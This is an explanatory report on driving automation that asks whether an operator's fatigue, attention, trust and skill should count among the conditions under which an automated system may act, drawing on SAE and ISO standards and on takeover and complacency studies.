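# Treating the human operator's state as part of an AI system's operating envelope

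## What is an operating envelope, and where does the human stand in it?

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which an automated system may act. For a car that steers itself, these conditions mostly concern the outside world, such as certain roads, certain speeds, and dry weather or light rain. Many automated systems also depend on an operator, the person who supervises the system or takes over when it reaches its limits. The operator may be a driver, someone controlling a vehicle from a distance or, more recently, the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with some independence. Engineers often leave the operator's state out of the conditions, even though operators get tired, look away, fall out of practice and come to trust a machine more than they should.

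A hands-free car of the kind sold in the United States keeps its lane and its distance on freeways. Its software checks the car's position against a stored map before the function engages, and the function stays off on city streets. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to keep watching the road and step in at once if the car meets something it cannot handle. *Road vehicles* (2025), a specification on driver readiness from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses the term "hands-off" because "hands-free" might suggest that the hands are free for other things. It says such cars typically use the angle of the driver's head and eyes to estimate whether the driver is looking at the road, and issue escalating alerts if not. An estimate of gaze doesn't show how the driver slept, whether the driver has ever practised an emergency takeover, or whether the driver expects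 the car to brake for a stationary truck.

The car therefore has a strict rule about the road but only a weak one about the person who must take over when it can't cope. Should designers and regulators include the operator's fatigue, attention, skill and trust in the conditions under which an automated system may act, as they already do with road type and weather?

### What the standards put in the domain

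Automotive engineers call the outside-world part of the envelope the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which also gave the industry its numbered levels of automation. It is published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a driving automation system or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". SAE's examples include limits of geography, weather and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One imagined vehicle has an ODD of a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

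The idea has a simple mathematical form. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, specifies an ODD as a set of statements, each comparing one attribute of the surroundings with a permitted value. A basic motorway system might have three:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The car is inside its ODD when all three statements are true at that time and place. If attribute 1 can take any value in a set D₁, attribute 2 any value in D₂ and so on, the product D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ contains every possible combination of values. The ODD is the part of that space in which engineers designed the system to operate safely. Shakeri restricts the space to the vehicle's physical surroundings, so it has no coordinate for the driver's drowsiness. That restriction comes from the definition, and an engineer could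 add a fourth statement, such as "driver's eyes on road = true", using the same mathematics.

The wording of J3016 does not rule out including the user's condition in an operational design domain (ODD), since SAE's list of conditions is expressly open-ended. But when SAE International discusses which variables belong in an ODD, its examples are road types, weather, lighting, geography, lane markings, roadside barriers and median strips, and do not include the user's condition.

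ISO's standard for writing ODDs, *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023), is more explicit. It sorts the attributes under three headings. Scenery covers fixed things such as zones, junctions and the drivable area. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. A manufacturer whose system can handle only light rain should set the limit at 2.5 mm per hour, and a system might have a lower maximum speed for wet roads than for dry ones. Under clause 7.2, the role of the driver or dispatcher is "not part of the ODD definition", although the definition has to be clear enough for that person to respect its limits.

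That sentence concerns the driver's role and not, strictly, the driver's fatigue. None of the attribute headings covers fatigue, which ISO addresses in separate publications, including *Road vehicles* (2020), a report on human performance and state in automated driving. ISO 34503 does leave limited room for such factors. An informative, non-binding annex introduces "operational design conditions", a wider notion that adds aspects of the vehicle's interior to the ODD, and the standard also lets users add their own attributes. Designers of autonomous ships have gone further with what they call an operational envelope, which includes the human's responsibilities from the start.

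Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous vehicles, gives a practical reason to think it matters which document a condition appears in. Engineers use the operational design domain (ODD) to choose test environments, to judge whether their data cover enough cases and to build simulations. If they leave out an important condition, it may go unexamined throughout the assurance process, and the hazard may appear only later, on the road. Hawkins also summarises earlier attempts to list what an ODD should contain. One of them, from the University of Waterloo, has a top-level heading for animals and describes cloud cover in detail, but it has no top-level heading for the person in the driver's seat.

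SAE J3016 leaves the person out of the operational design domain (ODD) because the level of automation already covers the human's role. The level describes how the human and the machine divide the work, and the ODD describes the conditions under which that division applies. SAE calls the two together a "usage specification".

### What each level expects of the person

The SAE levels are based on two concepts, the dynamic driving task and the fallback. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to hazards, and planning manoeuvres. It does not include choosing a destination. The fallback is what has to happen when the automation fails or leaves its ODD. Either somebody carries on driving, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop such as parking on the shoulder.

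| SAE level | What the automation does | What SAE expects of the person | Who keeps the car inside its ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warnings or brief emergency interventions at most | Drives | No ODD applies |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | The driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, steps in immediately | The driver |
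| 3, conditional automation | Performs the whole driving task | Need not supervise, but must be ready to take over on request | The system |
| 4, high automation | Performs the whole task and the fallback | Nothing; an occupant is a passenger and may sleep | The system |
| 5, full automation | The same, wherever a typical driver could manage | Nothing | No ODD limit |

Levels 2 and 3 are the difficult ones, because the car's safety depends on someone who is not driving in the ordinary sense. At Level 2, that person must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the role is odder, and SAE had to coin the term "fallback-ready user" for it. This user is "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle" and receptive both to the car's takeover requests and to obvious mechanical failures.

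SAE defines receptivity as an aspect of consciousness, the ability to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. It demands less than monitoring does. People can notice a fire alarm without watching it, and SAE wants the Level 3 user to be alert in that way. The user should feel the car pull to one side and act if a front tyre bursts, but isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror. After a takeover request, the automation keeps driving for "at least several seconds", and in that time a user who may have been reading has to take over the driving.

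On paper, Level 3 already requires the operator to be qualified, able and receptive, but it includes no check that they are. SAE International assigns roles according to the manufacturer's design, whatever the person is doing. In its own example, a user who has "improperly fallen asleep" in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car, and can no longer respond to a takeover request, is still the fallback-ready user.

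It is sensible that an SAE level does not depend on the driver's state. A level classifies a design, and a label that changed whenever a driver fell asleep would be of little use to a buyer or a regulator. SAE adds that the document is not a specification and imposes no requirements. But people use the levels as if they described a safety arrangement, and for that purpose they are incomplete, because they cover the system's limits but not the driver's fitness to take over. By definition, a Level 3 system permits engagement only inside its operational design domain (ODD), detects when it is about to leave the ODD and issues a timely request for the driver to take over. SAE does not include checking that anyone is fit to receive that request among the system's tasks. The car may have a strategy for when nobody responds, such as stopping in its lane, but SAE places that outside the taxonomy.

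J3016 defines user monitoring as assessing whether and how far the user is performing the assigned role. SAE describes it as a likely countermeasure to misuse and over-reliance, mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3. Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021) go further in *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, adding driver monitoring to SAE's table of roles as an actor at every level but the highest. At Level 3, they argue, monitoring has to establish whether the driver could take over now or in the near future, even while the car permits other activities. They also point to a gap at Level 4, where a passenger who chooses to start driving again would presumably be checked for fitness to drive, but J3016 does not explicitly provide for this.

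SAE last revised J3016 in April 2021, and a successor is in preparation. ISO publishes a technically equivalent version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which its catalogue marks as due for revision. The ISO/SAE project for a new edition began in August 2023. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) gather complaints about the taxonomy. They report a general consensus that it deals poorly with collaboration between humans and machines, and they want it updated, though they concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to produce. Their own evidence is limited to a workshop with seven experts and a reading of manuals and media coverage. But they also cite earlier research which found that 92% of European consumers thought self-driving cars were already available to buy, at a time when Europe had no Level 3 cars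 on the market. If buyers are that wrong about what is on sale, it seems optimistic to rely on them to know which of SAE's roles they have taken on.

### The driver as guardian of the boundary

The last column of the table implies that at Levels 1 and 2 the driver checks whether conditions are inside the ODD, while at Levels 3 and 4 the system does. In the MIT thesis *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, Cho (2020) calls this work ODD management, which means observing the available information and judging whether present conditions are inside the domain.

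Cho treats each relevant condition as one dimension of a space and defines the ODD as the region where the risk from the automation failing at its intended function stays acceptable. From recent accidents and research on human cognition, Cho built a model of how drivers manage the boundary of that region and identified three ways they can fail. First, the driver may be unable to observe the state that signals a violation. For example, a camera can lose the lane lines in low sun without any sign visible from the driver's seat. Second, the driver may miss a state that is observable, perhaps because a phone has just lit up. Third, the driver may not know the ODD, and so may see the rain without knowing that the designers excluded it. The causes Cho lists include poor observability, over-trust in the automation, a weak understanding of the automation or its domain, and wrong guesses about upcoming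 conditions. These are potential failure modes drawn from a model, and Cho's argument does not depend on how often each occurs.

Only the first of the three depends mainly on instruments and displays. The other two depend heavily on the driver's attention, trust and knowledge, which weakens the separation between SAE's two axes. The map in the hands-free car enforces one attribute of the ODD, the road type. Glare, roadworks and faded lane markings may be left to the driver, and if the driver is half asleep, nobody is enforcing those limits. Leaving the operator's state out of the envelope at Level 2 therefore removes more than one condition from it, because the weather limit also depends on the driver to apply it.

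### Four parts of operator state

"Operator state" here means four things, which change at different speeds. Attention changes in seconds, as when a driver glances at a message and back. Fatigue builds over minutes to hours. Trust calibration, the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in that situation, shifts over days or weeks as uneventful journeys accumulate. Skill grows or fades over months.

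These speeds are rough, and the evidence is firmer for the quick changes than for the slow ones. ISO's driver-readiness specification cites research in which people supervising partial automation became worse at spotting a rare visual target in as little as 15 minutes. It also puts the onset of drowsiness on long, monotonous roads at 20 to 30 minutes, even in manual driving. The first finding blurs the line between attention and fatigue, because a glance takes a second but the ability to keep watching can decline over 15 minutes. ISO says researchers still need more field data on longer exposure.

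Halin and colleagues instead divide the driver's state into drowsiness, mental workload, distraction, emotions and intoxication. ISO prefers the term "driver readiness", the driver's current ability to take on some or all of the driving safely, and splits it into availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene. Both schemes focus on the driver's state at a given moment, which suits monitoring by a dashboard sensor. Trust and skill deserve separate categories because a driver can look ready and still not act. In one test-track study that ISO cites, 21 of 76 participants hit an obstacle even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. When asked why they hadn't reacted, they said they had trusted the car to avoid it.

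Operator state also differs from rain and the other conditions now in an ODD because the automation itself seems to change it. Many of the studies in ISO's review found more drowsiness under automation than in manual driving on similar roads, and some drivers switch the automation on because they already feel drowsy, which then makes them drowsier. Most of the systems in those experiments could not monitor the driver's attention, and studies of crash and insurance records have so far found no effect of Level 2 use on road safety in either direction.

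## How well do drivers take back control, and what does fatigue change?

Most of what researchers know about takeovers comes from driving simulators, and the experiments tend to follow the same plan. A participant sits in a simulated car that drives itself for a while, usually with some other task to do. The car then issues a takeover request, normally a sound with a warning light, a set number of seconds before it would reach a hazard or leave its ODD. This interval is called the time budget. The researchers time the participant's response and examine the steering or braking that follows.

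In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They told the participants that the automation was flawless and didn't need watching, and gave them an absorbing visual task, which half did on a hand-held tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes the car ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident blocking the right lane. At that moment the takeover request sounded. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would reach the accident, and half had 7. The middle lane was empty, but they had to check their mirrors to know that. A comparison group drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

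Gold and colleagues measured the time to drivers' first deliberate input, defined as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way. Smaller movements only steady the car. The analysis excluded four participants who paid unusual attention to the road. With 5 seconds available, the remaining drivers braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds, they braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65, so more than half of the extra two seconds passed before they braked or steered.

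The driving that followed was rough in both groups. Peak acceleration, which combines braking and cornering and shows how near the tyres came to losing grip, averaged 6.81 m/s² in the 5-second group, against 2.89 for people who had been driving by hand. In the 7-second group it was 5.67, against 1.78. The difference between the two automated groups was not significant. Few participants looked over their shoulder before changing lane, and a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision in either group. The manual comparison groups had only five and eight drivers, so the ratios are approximate.

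When they acted, drivers in the 7-second automated group had more time left than manual drivers in the 5-second condition, but they manoeuvred more violently. This is most likely because they didn't know what was around them, whereas the manual drivers had been watching the traffic.

### Why hands come back before understanding

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that the time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Drivers can put their hands on the wheel without knowing anything about the traffic, but choosing between braking and changing lane takes longer because they need several separate looks to find out how fast the car is going and what is ahead, alongside and behind.

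*PADA-AD Test*, which sets out a standardised test of takeover performance, describes an earlier set-up in which drivers have to do all this from scratch. The simulator's view of the road goes black during the automated drive and returns only with the takeover request. The driver then has to steer around an obstacle in the middle lane, going left or right depending on the traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

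The first reaction and the recovery of control also depend on different factors. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers went through 18 simulated scenarios and took 3.12 seconds on average to react. Visibility, the gap to the car ahead and that car's braking had no significant effect on reaction time. The gap and the braking did affect how long drivers then needed to bring their own car under control.

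Drivers can take much longer to steady the car after taking back control than they take to first react. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway in Leeds. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes. In another it switched off whenever an eye tracker found that the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds or more. Either way it came back on about a minute later. In both drives, the car's wandering within its lane took 35 to 40 seconds to settle, more than ten times as long as a typical first reaction.

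After roughly the first ten seconds, drivers held their lane more steadily when the automation switched off at fixed intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect to. But distraction may explain some of the gap, because the gaze-triggered system was designed to hand over the car after the driver had spent ten seconds looking elsewhere. The result also shows a risk of switching the automation off when a driver is inattentive, since that driver then has to take control. The rule did change behaviour, and by the third switch-off about half of the drivers had learned to keep the automation on by keeping their eyes forward.

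### Averages and the slow tail

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times. It includes 520 average times, one for each experimental condition, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with most near the short end and a long tail of slower ones.

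Even that range understates how much drivers differ, because each of the 520 figures is an average over a group. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), a reanalysis of the same data, found only one average above 8.7 seconds and discarded it as an outlier. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported individual takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution, because a single figure hides the slow takeovers that designers most need to allow for.

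A driver who takes over slowly may still be fit to drive. The longest average takeover time in Zhang's collection came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to respond from the motivation to do so. When drivers have time, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before touching the controls. A takeover time measured under those conditions can't show how fast the same person could have acted in an emergency.

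The published average also errs in the other direction, which matters more for safety, because it leaves out the few participants in some experiments who never reacted at all. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and the standard deviation rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to make times vary more between drivers. They warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe. Crashes may come from drivers at the far end of the distribution, such as one who has fallen asleep, and an average is a poor guide to how those drivers will respond.

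*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, also finds that drivers take longer when they have a larger time budget. But it associates urgent requests with takeover times 36.7% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortened them. It also finds quicker takeovers in heavy traffic, where Zhang and colleagues found slower ones. Comparing across studies can produce such disagreements because an experiment with more traffic usually differs in several other ways too. As Shi and Bengler (2022) point out, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) reduced one source of confusion by limiting their meta-analysis to Level 3 studies. Zhang and colleagues had pooled these with Level 2 studies, in which the driver is supposed to be watching the road already. Weaver and DeLucia tested the effects of the time budget, other activities and the information that drivers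 receive.

The 51-study review also links shorter takeover times to harder braking and cornering, more weaving and a moderate increase in crashes. Some of that must come from urgency, since an emergency calls for both a fast response and hard braking or steering. Takeover time alone is still a poor measure of how well a driver takes back control.

How much time should a car allow, then? Researchers have suggested budgets from 5 to 15 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues, who note that 7 seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers and that several studies doubt it is enough. They would rather have the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a margin:

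time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Liang and colleagues calculated that the time budgets recommended by earlier researchers allow an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The driver's first response therefore takes up less than a third of the total, and the rest is for steadying the car and completing the manoeuvre.

The formula uses the driver's state directly, so a tired driver with a longer predicted takeover time would get an earlier request. But the car has to make its prediction before the driver has done anything, and it can't give 15 seconds' warning if its sensors cover only the next 7 seconds of road. Drivers may also mistake a request that comes too early for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve and then worsen as the time budget grows, but this is a qualitative pattern without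 a fixed peak.

### Phones, tablets and other tasks

What drivers were doing just before the request greatly affects how well they take back control, especially if they were holding something. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which keeps most other things equal.

| Comparison within the same experiment | Average change in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
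|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget against shorter | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Using a hand-held device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed against alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with hands free against no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover against first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Audible request against visual only | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

A driver reading from a mounted screen takes back control only slightly more slowly than one with nothing to do, but a driver holding a tablet has to put it down first. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. They found no significant effect on average takeover time from tasks that involved listening or hard thinking, and no consistent effect of age.

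Their statistical model, which uses all 520 averages, gives a smaller figure for hand-held devices. The model predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time as a sum of terms, one for each factor, so each factor multiplies the predicted time. For an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request and a hands-free visual task, the model predicts 2.15 seconds. Holding a device adds 0.231 to the logarithm, which multiplies the time by e^0.231, or about 1.26, and raises the prediction to 2.71 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels almost 19 metres in the extra 0.56 seconds.

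In their own experiment, Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who held the tablet and those who used the console screen. Their analysis included 28 people spread over two time budgets, so they could easily have missed a half-second delay.

Zhang and colleagues recommend barring drivers from hand-held tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer alternative. This condition on the operator would be fairly easy to write down, because a driver either is or isn't holding a phone. A condition on fatigue would be harder to write, because fatigue comes in degrees.

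### Fatigue from lost sleep and fatigue from watching

Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis because too few of the 129 studies had recorded it. The evidence on fatigue therefore comes from a smaller group of experiments, which deal with more than one condition. Liang and colleagues define drowsiness as a strong inclination to sleep, and fatigue as a broader exhaustion that can come from hard mental work or long passive monitoring, so a driver can be fatigued without being sleepy. The source of the tiredness also matters. Some drivers start the trip short of sleep, while others start rested and tire because supervising a machine is monotonous.

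*Tiredness and level 3*, from the German insurers' accident research body UDV, reports a 2016 experiment on how well tired and rested drivers take back control. Sixty people drove a simulator at the Technical University of Braunschweig. Half of them slept no more than five hours the night before, avoided caffeine and drove between 8 p.m. and midnight. The other half slept normally and drove in the morning or afternoon. In each half, 15 people had Level 3 automation and 15 drove by hand.

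Trained observers watched each driver's face through an infrared camera. Every five minutes they counted signs such as yawns and slow eyelid closures, and turned the count into a score from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired). For the sleep-deprived drivers, the observers triggered the takeover request once the score reached 3, the start of moderate tiredness. The rested drivers received the request after about an hour, whatever their score. The request came as heavy rain began, and about 5 seconds later the car in front braked from 120 to 80 km/h.

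UDV reports the time by which 90% of drivers had completed each step, which is more useful than an average for judging slow responders. Among moderately tired drivers using automation, 90% had looked at the road within 1 second, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 3 to 4 seconds, and had switched the automation off after 6 to 7. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have glanced at the mirror and the speedometer, which UDV treats as signs that the driver is becoming aware of the situation. A car at 120 km/h travels 400 to 500 metres in that time. People already driving by hand in the same situation made these glances up to 6 seconds sooner.

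Apart from the first look at the road, the tired drivers' times were similar to those of alert drivers in an earlier UDV experiment who had been deeply absorbed in another task. The tired drivers had no other task, so a phone ban would not have helped them. Nearly all of them would have passed a test of whether the driver looks up when a warning sounds.

These figures warrant caution because the 90% mark in a group of 15 depends on one or two people, and because a driver may understand the traffic without glancing at the speedometer. The experiment is also poorly suited to deciding which kind of fatigue is worse, because the sleep-deprived drivers differed from the rested ones not only in sleep but also in time of day, lighting and often how long they had been driving.

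Even extremely drowsy drivers can notice a takeover request and react to it without a significant delay when the situation is simple. This finding is weak evidence about how well the same drivers would judge a gap in traffic ten seconds later, because it concerns only reaction time.

A study on a Swedish motorway comes closer to separating the effect of lost sleep from that of automation. *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* tested 89 drivers by day after a full night's sleep and at night after sleep deprivation, with and without Level 2 automation. Its measures included the drivers' own ratings, blink length and heart rate. Driving at night after sleep loss made people markedly sleepier, while the automation had only a slight effect. The result concerns sleepiness rather than takeover quality, but it suggests that how a driver slept can matter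 more than whether the car was steering. This differs somewhat from the many studies in ISO's review that found more drowsiness under automation. One possible explanation is that a real motorway at night offers more to look at than a simulated one.

If monotony does cause part of the problem, giving the driver something to do might help. Halin and colleagues cite work suggesting that some mental workload during automation could lead to a better takeover, but they note that studies contradict one another. The findings on hand-held devices limit this idea, because an activity that keeps drivers awake may also occupy their hands.

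Waking from sleep is a different problem, chiefly at Level 4, where the occupant may sleep. People who have just woken can have sleep inertia, a period of grogginess in which reactions and judgement may be worse. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) argues that the several seconds typical of research on distraction are too few for a sleeper to adjust the seat, regain control and recover. The extra 1.19 seconds for closed eyes in Zhang's collection doesn't measure this delay, because closing one's eyes is not the same as sleeping.

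The procedure in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* illustrates how a car can hand control to a sleeping driver. The simulated car reclined the driver's backrest to 45 degrees once the automation was on. At a takeover request, it raised the seat, showed a red steering-wheel symbol and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds and then continuously for the last 5, after which the car came to a stop. Thirty seconds is more than four times as long as researchers commonly give distracted drivers.

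### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected took place in a real car. Simulators can make takeover times longer or shorter than they would be on the road. Participants may act more slowly because they know they can't be hurt. But they have also practised and expect something to happen, which can make them faster, and most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, while a driver on a real motorway might go months without a request. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect may carry over to the road even where its size in seconds does not.

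Liang and colleagues report an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds in one set of 1,143 real takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's mostly simulated collection. The gap could come from differences in the drivers, the situations or the definition of a takeover, so it isn't a reliable correction factor for simulator results.

Wang and Zhou studied takeovers in ordinary traffic using recordings from Level 2 cars. Some ran openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to their vehicles, and others used the manufacturer's own system. They selected 6,206 takeovers during lane keeping or car following from a dataset covering 364 drivers, and excluded takeovers made to turn, change lane or stop at a junction. Many of these drivers took over without any request, so there was no signal from which to measure their reaction time. In 65.6% of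 the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle in front when the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the 5 seconds after disengagement than in the 5 seconds before, so the danger was still growing after the driver took over.

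The reason is partly mechanical. If b is the amount by which the driver's car is slowing faster than the car ahead, the time to collision (TTC) changes at the rate

d(TTC)/dt = −1 + s × b / c²

Time to collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. It starts to recover only when the driver's deceleration relative to that car exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. For example, a car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. That time keeps falling, even if the driver is already braking, until the car is slowing by more than 2.5 m/s² relative to the one ahead. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that the median closing conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve and that about a quarter remained unresolved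 after 5 seconds.

Drivers often take over because a conflict is already developing, so some worsening is expected with any driver. Without a matched group of manual drivers, these figures can't show that automation made people slower to recover. They do support the simulator finding that a takeover begins with the first input and that much of the risk comes afterward. The dataset's clips show the road ahead but not the driver, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the drivers who took longest were tired.

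## How do skill, experience and trust affect supervision?

A rested driver who is watching the road may still not intervene in an emergency because they expect the car to handle it. Drivers form such beliefs about the car mostly by using it.

### When trust fits the machine

In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later research builds on, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. A driver's reliance may not match their trust, because workload and self-confidence also affect whether they hand over control.

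Trust is poorly calibrated when it exceeds the machine's capabilities, which Lee and See call overtrust, or falls short of them, which they call distrust. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity might rely on the car's lane keeping but not on its response to a stationary lorry. If that trust also has high temporal specificity, it falls when fog comes down and rises when the fog clears.

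Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for how people respond to automation. Use is switching automation on or off by choice, misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it, often after false alarms. Their fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers who automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

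Lee and See's example of over-reliance is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene after a navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* include an example of disuse. One Tesla driver said the car braked from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear interstate for no reason, and the driver then left the system off for about a month. Kraus (2019) points out in *The more you know* that disuse is also harmful if the automation would have driven more safely than the person.

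A small example with invented numbers shows why nobody can judge trust without knowing the road. A driver sees an obstacle and can either brake at once or wait for the car to brake. Let the nuisance of braking by hand cost 1 and a crash cost 1,000. If the car fails to brake with probability p, waiting costs 1,000p on average, so it is the better choice only when

1,000 × p < 1, or p < 0.001

Suppose the car misses one obstacle in 10,000 on a motorway, where nearly every obstacle is a moving vehicle, and 3 in 100 on a country road with parked cars and fallen branches. The expected loss from waiting instead of braking is 0.1 on the motorway, which is less than the loss from braking, but 30 on the country road. A driver who trusts the car equally on both roads, believing it misses one obstacle in 10,000, is right on the motorway but underestimates the miss rate by a factor of 300 on the country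 road. Drivers sometimes wait on both kinds of road, although under SAE Level 2 they aren't supposed to wait on either.

A limit on trust would therefore have to depend on how the driver's expectations compare with the car's abilities on that stretch of road, unlike a blood alcohol limit, which is the same number everywhere.

### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

The best evidence that such expectations matter comes from a Volvo study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, each sat at the wheel of a car. Special software made the car follow a robot-controlled vehicle almost perfectly at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the vehicle in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about 3 seconds before the driver would reach it. Drivers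 could also have glimpsed the object on a bend, 14 seconds before reaching it.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers received short instructions to supervise the car, with no reminders if they stopped supervising. Eleven looked away for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one gazed at the middle of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered around it. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody hit anything.

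Victor and colleagues then removed the automatic braking and tried to make drivers more attentive. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual on the car's limits and received warnings when they looked away too much. Another 60 had half an hour of training, including a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle. Half of them also received reminders to hold the wheel.

The reminders made drivers watch the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, these 76 drivers had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Yet 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle.

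ISO cites this test-track study in its work on driver readiness. All 21 drivers had looked towards the object while it was visible, but only seven had their hands on the wheel. The evidence about hands comes from the trained group, in which nine of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, as did seven of the 30 without them. The difference is well within chance, but a modest benefit could go undetected in groups of this size.

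Victor and colleagues asked the drivers why they had not acted in time, and the main reason they gave was trust. One had been about to steer but thought the car would avoid the bag. Eleven of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to do something.

To avoid the object, a driver has to see it, conclude that the car will not respond, and then steer or brake. A driver who expects the car to act will wait for some sign that it won't, and the wait can use up most of the 3 seconds. An eye tracker tests only the first step, so it can miss large differences in readiness to act between drivers whose gaze is identical.

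However, 38% of the trained drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object, so requiring drivers to watch the road probably removes some of the risk. Some drivers may also have looked without taking in what they saw, since about half of those who crashed said they hadn't noticed the object before the vehicle in front swerved. Victor and colleagues think the drivers more likely crashed because they wrongly predicted what the car would do, but a gaze test would miss either problem.

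The 28% figure comes from an empty track with test staff in the car, so it is not an estimate of what would happen in traffic. Some drivers said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The automation was also smoother than an ordinary production system, so drivers may have trusted it more.

### Complacency and the second task

Psychologists had produced something similar 25 years earlier. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high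 every 10 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. Their lapses seem to have come more from the automation's consistency than from its quality, because this group included people whose automation was consistently poor. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

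That second result applies to driving. A Level 2 driver's only assigned task is to supervise, so drivers should resemble the people who did well, but they add a second task of their own, such as using a phone or eating. The experiment isn't conclusive, because vigilance also declined in the research on partial automation that ISO reviewed. But it suggests that complacency is partly a choice about where to direct attention, and that drivers choose differently once they trust the car.

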